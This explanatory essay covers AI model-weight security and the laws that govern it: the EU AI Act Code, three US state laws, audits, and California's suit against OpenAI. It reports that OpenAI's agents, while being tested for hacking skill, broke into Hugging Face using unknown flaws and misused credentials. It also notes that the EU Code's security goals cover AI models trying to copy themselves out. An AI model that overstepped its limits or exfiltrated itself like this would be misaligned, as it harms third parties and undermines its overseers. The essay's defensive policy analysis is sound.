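Those who think attackers gain more point out that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must fix them all, and that attackers don't have to wait for maintainers, tests or scheduled downtime. AI also lets attackers try far more lines of attack, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some of these attackers used cheap open models, so developers of restricted models can't stop them by closing their accounts.

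In the same report, however, the agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Defenders also have the source code, can search it before release, and can protect every user with one repair. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher judged that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. By November, VulnCheck had tracked 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two.

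That last figure is weak evidence because it covers flaws that defenders found and reported, while an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has good reason to keep it secret. The agency's finding is more useful to a developer because it describes real attacks, although it is probably weak evidence about the best state operations, which are harder to detect.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs could eventually end the race to patch flaws, because a program proven free of a certain kind of flaw never needs a patch for it. But Galois sells verification, and most existing software has no such proof. In the meantime, whether AI discovery of flaws helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly each organisation installs patches. A developer that updates within days probably benefits, while one that freezes its cluster for months leaves old flaws open to better-equipped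 attackers.

States that hoard zero-days may lose some of them as defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a state knows 20 zero-days that could each get it to Tarn's weights, and that AI searches and quick patching have a 70 per cent chance of removing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If the chance of removing each flaw were 95 per cent, the state would still have a way in 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Tarn could also reduce the amount of software that can reach the weights. If only two of the 20 flaws were in that software, the state's chance of having a way in would fall to about 10 per cent.

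## From voluntary promises to legal duties

Tarn Labs, our fictional developer, could adopt every measure described so far or none. For years, real AI developers had much the same freedom. Governments first tried to influence developers by being their customers, then asked them for promises, and have since begun to pass laws.

### Purchasing rules and promises

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds intrusion became public. It gave federal agencies 180 days to "adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption" in their own systems. It also told NIST to write guidance on secure development for the software that agencies bought, which had to include MFA for the suppliers' programmers. NIST responded with the revised SSDF. From 2022 the White House budget office required suppliers to sign a statement that they followed practices drawn from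 the SSDF, so suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. The budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide what to ask for.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made commitments at the White House. They promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights, to limit access to people whose jobs required it, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The commitments didn't mention MFA or coding practices, and they set no penalty for breaking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues later looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept such promises. In their 2025 paper, the companies scored an average of 17 per cent for protecting weights, and 11 scored zero. A company can protect its weights without publishing evidence, but outsiders then can't check that it has.

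The presidential order of October 2023 went further by requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights. That duty ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

In November 2023, the UK and US cybersecurity agencies published joint guidelines for secure AI development, supported by agencies from 16 other countries. The guidelines build on the SSDF and cover design, development, deployment and operation. They recommend "appropriate access controls" on models, data and training systems, and hashes or signatures of model files. The guidelines are advisory, as is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which was meant to become the basis of a global standard.

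### The EU's duty and its list of measures

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". The detail is in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies can use to show that they comply. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet Article 55 in some other way.

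A signatory first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. It must also cover outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, a description that closely matches RAND's third grade of attack. States are not named, so the goal must cover them only if the signatory expects them to attack.

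The Code's measures include MFA for both the company's network and access to unreleased weights. The company must recheck who is authorized to access those weights at least every six months. Any software interface that can reach the weights needs a thorough review by a security team, an automated review as strict as the company's best, or both. The company must also keep a register of every stored copy, check the backgrounds of people who might get access, and limit how fast data can leave.

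The Code doesn't require phishing-resistant MFA, so a text-message code would satisfy its wording. A regulator could still object, because a text-message code would hardly meet the goal of stopping ten professional attackers. The Code also applies MFA to "required software and persons", although software can't complete steps that need a person, such as touching a security key. In such cases, a signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the choice in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

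Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission has said that technical discussions with companies will remain the AI Office's first tool. A European small-business group quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* thought this approach too quiet and complained that Europe had met the July intrusion at Hugging Face with "silence".

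### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025), but a company must follow the framework it writes and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million and independent audits from 2030, but dropped both.

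The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December 2025 required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which requires companies to describe "in detail" how they protect unreleased weights. This requires more than California's plan, but companies no longer have to show that their protections are reasonable. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

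Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but its most important duties start later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies must publish a framework and submit to a yearly outside audit starting 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no comparable audit in the other two states.

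| Rule | MFA | Secure development | Insider threats | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2021 | Named | Named | No | No |
| White House commitments, 2023 | No | No | Named | No |
| UK and US guidelines, 2023 | Access controls in general | Named | No | No |
| EU Code, 2025 | Named | Review of code that can reach weights | Named | If in-house expertise is inadequate |
| California SB 53 | Plan only | Plan only | A topic for the plan | No |
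| New York RAISE Act | Plan only | Plan only | A topic for the plan | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Plan only | Plan only | A topic for the plan | Yearly from 2028 |

*Sources: the texts of the rules.*

All three state laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly copies Tarn's weights and Tarn finds out. If Tarn has signed the EU Code, it must tell the AI Office within five days, but the theft alone would not require it to tell any of the three states. The public may not learn of the report to the AI Office.

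### Naming controls or stating an outcome

A rule can require a specific control, such as MFA, or an outcome, such as adequate protection. The best argument for requiring specific controls is that an inspector can check them before anything goes wrong, for example by confirming that every account that can reach the weights needs a second factor. It is much harder to tell whether protection is adequate, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. A regulator who discovers the failure afterwards can impose a fine but can't get the weights back.

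The best argument for laws that state an outcome, rather than name specific controls, is that attackers and good practice both change faster than laws. Many organisations used to make staff change their passwords regularly, and NIST now tells sites to stop. A law requiring those changes would have prolonged a bad practice. Named controls can also miss the route an attacker takes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face relied mainly on credentials belonging to programs, so a rule requiring MFA for employees would not have stopped them.

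The EU Code combines the two by listing measures and accepting alternatives that work as well. This seems the better design because the list sets a minimum that can still change. But it needs a regulator who can tell whether an alternative is effective or merely convenient. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to pay much more for technical talent. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also doubt that governments have enough expertise, and warn that leaving companies so much discretion could weaken the Act's limits on AI agents.

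The American states rely on publication instead, which costs the state little and lets customers and journalists compare companies. It also gives each company a reason to be vague. If Tarn writes that every employee must use a security key, one forgotten account could lead to a penalty, whereas a violation would be hard to prove if Tarn had written only that it applies strong access controls.

### What the published plans commit companies to

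In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much 12 companies had promised by scoring their frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

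Many of the commitments were too loose to test. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would act "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal planning tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They add that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53.

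The scores are weak evidence of how well any company protects its weights, because the researchers only checked whether its documents contained a commitment. They did not assess the commitment's quality or inspect the company's systems. A company might also leave out details that would help attackers, as the state laws allow. Some frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since then.

### Audits

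An auditor can look at what a company leaves out of its public documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, with information security as one of four areas. The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, its near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and the paper says the top two levels are not yet feasible.

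Suppose Tarn's framework promises that a second person approves every employee's access to the weights. An auditor could compare the storage system's log, which shows 480 such accesses in a year, with the approval system's log, which shows 471 approvals. Tarn would have to explain the nine accesses without a recorded approval. If the framework said only that Tarn limits access "as appropriate", the auditor would have no specific requirement to check the logs against. At the lower levels, the auditor would have to trust that nobody had edited the logs.

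This example shows a limit of the Illinois audit, which tests whether a company complies with the law, and therefore with its own framework, but not whether that framework is strong enough to stop a thief. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, which could reveal that the company hasn't put its plan into practice. The law requires auditors to have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't mention expertise in computer security. An auditing firm could be good at testing whether a model helps with weapons and know little about how to examine a login system.

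The company chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois bars each from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues want stronger safeguards, including standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and a non-profit body that oversees auditors under government-approved standards. They also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. Otherwise, under a yearly audit, Tarn could replace its approval system a week after the auditors leave and rely on the old report for most of a year.

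Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they may gain from demand for audits. Their main argument does not depend on that interest, since companies in other industries already let outsiders inspect confidential records. It is less certain that enough people will be able to do the audits well by 2028.

### Letting evaluators in without widening access

Giving outside evaluators access to a model creates a security problem. The EU Code asks companies to give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It also asks companies to limit how many people can reach the weights without going through a hardened interface. Both requests are reasonable, because an evaluator who sees only the safeguarded model's answers may miss a dangerous ability, while each additional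 person with access is someone an attacker can trick, hack or bribe.

Suppose ten people at Tarn can open the weights, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of having their account compromised. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If Tarn also gives this access to 15 evaluators from three firms, the chance rises to 40 per cent. In one reported case, people used Claude Mythos Preview without permission by getting in with the credentials of a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models.

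Much of the conflict disappears if evaluators can study the model without being able to copy it. Tarn could let them run tests and see its internal calculations through an interface that limits how much data leaves. The limit matters because detailed outputs can reveal weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one whole layer from each of two older OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries, for less than $20.

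Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Illinois allows companies to require this, and to restrict copying and note-taking. These rules protect secrets, but a company could also use them to obstruct an audit. An auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will struggle to compare thousands of log entries. It would be safer to let the auditor run an analysis on Tarn's own machines and take away only the totals.

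Evaluators' security has to match their access. The Code requires them to have suitable information security, and companies have to check the backgrounds of contractors who might be able to read or change unreleased weights. Tarn could also give the evaluators company-managed laptops and security keys, and end their access on the last day of the test.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can enforce rules written for AI, but it can also sue a company over harm that it says weak safeguards caused. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. It is well established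 that the agents broke in, but no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is legally responsible.

The word "foreseeable" is likely to matter. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so it had reason to expect that they might attack whatever they could reach. But the agents used previously unknown flaws, and a court might find that a careful company could not have predicted the route they took. Hugging Face's own mistakes, such as giving programs far more access than they needed, made the damage worse. In an ordinary California negligence case, a victim's carelessness usually reduces the damages owed without ending the claim, though a suit by the state may rest on different law.

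A court deciding what counts as adequate safeguards could look to published standards, though a settlement would leave that question open. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU Code's security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. If an American court treated the chapter as a minimum standard, the Code could affect companies that never signed it.

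Even a clear win for California would not settle who pays for harm done with stolen weights, because this case concerns agents that a company was running itself. If a thief copied Tarn's model and used it to attack a hospital, Tarn could argue that the thief's crime, not its own weak logins, caused the harm. The hospital would have to show that Tarn should have expected both the theft and the attack.
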